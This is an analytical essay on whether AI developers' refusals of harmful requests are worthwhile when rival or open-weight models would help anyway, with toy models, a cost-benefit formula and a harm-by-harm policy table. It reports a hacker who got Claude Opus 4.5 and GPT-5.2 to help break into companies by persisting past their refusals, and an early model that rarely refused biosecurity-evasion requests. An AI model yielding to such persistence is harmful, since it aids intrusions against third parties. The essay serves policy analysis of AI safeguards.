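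The clause may not last. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, the company's November assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), still uses the framework's risk levels.

Staying stricter than a rival requires little if the rival is an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove, so OpenAI's condition about overall risk has to be the main constraint. Even under that condition, small increases can add up. If ten decisions in a row each raise overall risk by 5 percent, and each developer measures the increase from the level the previous decision left, risk ends up 63 percent higher without anyone having made a large change.

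### If every developer reasons this way

Suppose five providers offer equally good help, and people who want to do harm try them in random order. When a provider refuses, 20 percent of the people it turns away give up and the rest try another. If only one provider refuses, 20 percent of people try it first and 20 percent of those give up, so its refusals stop 4 percent of the total.

| Providers that refuse | People stopped | Added by the latest refusal |
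|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4 points |
| 2 | 10% | 6 points |
| 3 | 18% | 8 points |
| 4 | 33% | 15 points |
| 5 | 100% | 67 points |

Suppose four of five providers refuse, and 80 percent of people try another provider after each refusal. The provider that helps is equally likely to be the first, second, third, fourth or fifth that a person tries, so the share of people who reach it is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ÷ 5, or 67 percent. If the fifth provider also refuses, none of them gets help.

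If a developer's four rivals all help, its own refusal would stop only 4 percent of people from getting help. But if all five developers act on that reasoning, everyone gets help, even though they could have stopped everyone by all refusing. The first developer to start helping does most of the damage, and each one that follows adds less.

Developers could get stuck in a situation where none of them refuse or all of them do. Suppose each of five developers will accept the drawbacks of refusing, such as lost customers, only if its refusal stops at least 10 percent of people. No developer will refuse first, because the first refusal stops only 4 percent, and each will join only if at least three others already refuse. Once all five refuse, none will stop refusing.

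When rivals may supply what a developer refuses, it makes sense for the developer to make promises that depend on what those rivals do, and Anthropic has made some. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it has promised to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it can. If it is clearly ahead, it says it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. These promises cover only models capable enough to automate AI research, so they don't settle what today's chatbots should refuse.

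Developers sometimes make sacrifices without waiting for others to do the same. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this as a major sacrifice for its research. But a company can more easily withstand a short pause than a permanent loss of customers.

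The example depends heavily on whether people know which provider is lax. Those who know go straight to it, so the other four providers' refusals don't stop them. Most professional criminals probably know, since some forums have threads that rank models. A teenager acting on a grudge is more likely to try whatever model is on his phone.

If the same 20 percent of people always stop at the first refusal and the others never stop, four refusals stop only 16 percent of people instead of 33 percent. But people don't choose chatbots at random. If half of them try one popular chatbot first, its refusal alone stops 10 percent, so the marginal risk argument is weaker for a market leader than for a small company.

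### What a few months are worth

Even if open-weight models will soon match a closed one, refusing can prevent attacks in the meantime and give defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals get the same abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window".

When a refusal only delays misuse, its value depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and open-weight models will match it in five months. If defenders fix 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month, about 440 will be left when criminals get an equally good model. If they fix 2 percent a month, about 900 will be left, and refusing will mostly have postponed the attacks.

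Defenders need the strongest model during those months, so refusing everyone wastes much of the delay. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to allow advanced hacking work first for a small group of testers and then for defenders in its Daybreak programme. In one test, the model had already found and exploited two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The company admitted that its safeguards would obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted.

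In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on securing computer systems and to assume that everyone will one day have a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk.

Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but he eventually got every request answered. Uren adds that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model he could run himself.

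The case shows that the safeguards on those two models failed against one persistent person of modest skill, not that all safeguards must fail. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get past its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals can provide a five-month delay only if they hold that long, and OpenAI found that resistance had worsened in the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and had to adjust what they refuse.

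Uren is probably right about routine hacking, where open-weight models are already good enough. His prediction about Mythos 5 has also partly come true, because Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches it at hacking, though not on a desktop computer. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers have seen aren't very good.

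Calling the debate moot goes too far, however. Uren himself expects securing government and private systems to be hard work, and refusals give defenders some of the time they need to do it. In the same newsletter, he defends police operations against cybercrime services because they forced criminals to spend time and effort rebuilding, even though one service, SystemBC, came back within three months and another, Bumblebee, within about five. The same reasoning supports temporary limits on AI models, but nobody can take back a released model the way police can seize a rebuilt service.

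### Four kinds of harm

Whether a refusal is worthwhile also depends on how many lawful users it affects. Let *m* be the share of people making a given request who intend harm, *h* the harm each of them would do with the model's help, and *p* the share of that harm that refusing prevents, which depends on *b*, *s* and *q* as before. Let *c* be the cost to each lawful user of being refused. Refusing does more good than harm if

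*m* × *h* × *p* > (1 − *m*) × *c*

Suppose one in 100 people who make a certain request is a fraudster who would steal $5,000, and refusing prevents only 5 percent of the harm because good substitutes are available. Refusing then saves an average of $2.50 per request, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs lawful users more than that per request. Now suppose one requester in a million would do $10 billion of damage, and refusing again prevents only 5 percent of the harm. It then saves an average of $500 per request. The marginal risk argument can therefore be decisive for a minor harm but weak for a catastrophic one, even when the substitutes are equally good.

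| Harm | Best substitute | Persistence | Severity | Cost of refusing lawful users | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | Nearly equal | High | Small per victim, large in total | High if the model refuses ordinary sales emails | Refuse openly fraudulent requests, and look for bulk misuse |
| Routine hacking | Nearly equal for skilled users | High | Moderate | High for defenders | Answer most ambiguous requests, except from suspicious accounts |
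| Hacking that only the newest models can do | Months behind | High | Severe | High, but many are specialists who can prove who they are | Refuse by default and give defenders early access |
| Biological weapons | Varies with the task | High among very few people | Catastrophic | Significant for biologists, fewer of whom need the riskiest help | Refuse whatever rivals do, with exceptions for verified researchers |
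| Impulsive violence or self-harm | Often good enough | Often brief | Severe | Low if the model keeps talking | Refuse the dangerous help and continue the conversation |

A developer loses little by refusing open requests for scams, since hardly any lawful users make them. It would lose much more by refusing to write every persuasive email that might be part of one. The case for refusing is stronger when the model would run the scam itself, contacting victims and answering their replies, because a weaker substitute would then have more chances to make a mistake.

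A developer can vary its rules on hacking by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of ambiguous requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, most defenders avoid these extra refusals. Varying the rules by user also lets a developer loosen them in stages when open-weight models catch up. It could loosen them first for verified defenders, because beginners cannot as easily switch to an equally capable model that runs on a data-centre server. The hacker in Addis Ababa might have struggled to set up such a model, though Uren disagrees, and a familiar chatbot that started agreeing to help would reach many people like him.

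The few people who would try to make biological weapons are probably persistent, but they may need help that is hard to find. Anthropic's policy distinguishes known weapons, which a model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make, from new ones that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present protections, even if rivals' protections are weaker. Delaying an attack is worth less here than in software, because a software patch may take days while vaccines and other defences can take years. But a delay of even a few months is valuable when one attack could kill very many people.

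Developers need more than one safeguard against a harm this severe. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its external filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have stopped the requests that the early model did not refuse.

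Impulsive violence and self-harm are the reverse of fraud. The person can usually find the information elsewhere, so *q* may be close to 1, but the impulse may pass before they do, as it apparently did for many people after Britain's gas became safer. In that case, a rival's laxity matters less. Ending the conversation could be a mistake, though, because someone in distress may then turn to a forum where others encourage them. The model can withhold a method and still continue the conversation, suggest a crisis line or urge the person to call a friend. Delay is less likely to stop someone who plans violence over months, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter may have done. In such cases, a report to the police could do more than another refusal.

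### Rules that bind every provider

A law requiring every provider to refuse would address the objection that a rival will help anyway. The EU is attempting this for one kind of harm with its ban on nudification systems. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to coordinate their standards so that developers don't compete by moving to the country with the laxest ones.

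Existing laws on severe risks require less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so a framework that allows a developer to relax its safeguards when rivals do could presumably comply. Stricter common rules would have drawbacks too, including the risk of a more concentrated market.

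Models that are already public limit what any such law can do. Suppose an uncensored open-weight model joins the five providers in the earlier example, and the law makes all five refuse. If people try the six sources in random order, the refusals stop about 39 percent of them, whereas without the open-weight model they would stop everyone. If people try the open-weight model last, 67 percent give up before reaching it. If they know about it from the start and can run it easily, the refusals stop nobody.

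Regulators can still make that model harder to find and use. OpenAI wants governments to place security duties on developers and on services that host models. Rules for hosts could affect many people who would otherwise rent access to the largest open-weight models. These rules would do little about small models on private computers, or about hosts in countries that don't enforce them.

Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. American or European laws can regulate local services that offer these models, but they can't stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights in China. An international standard could still cover unreleased models. It would be most useful for abilities that only a few closed models have, because delaying the release of an equally capable model without safeguards gives defenders more time to prepare.
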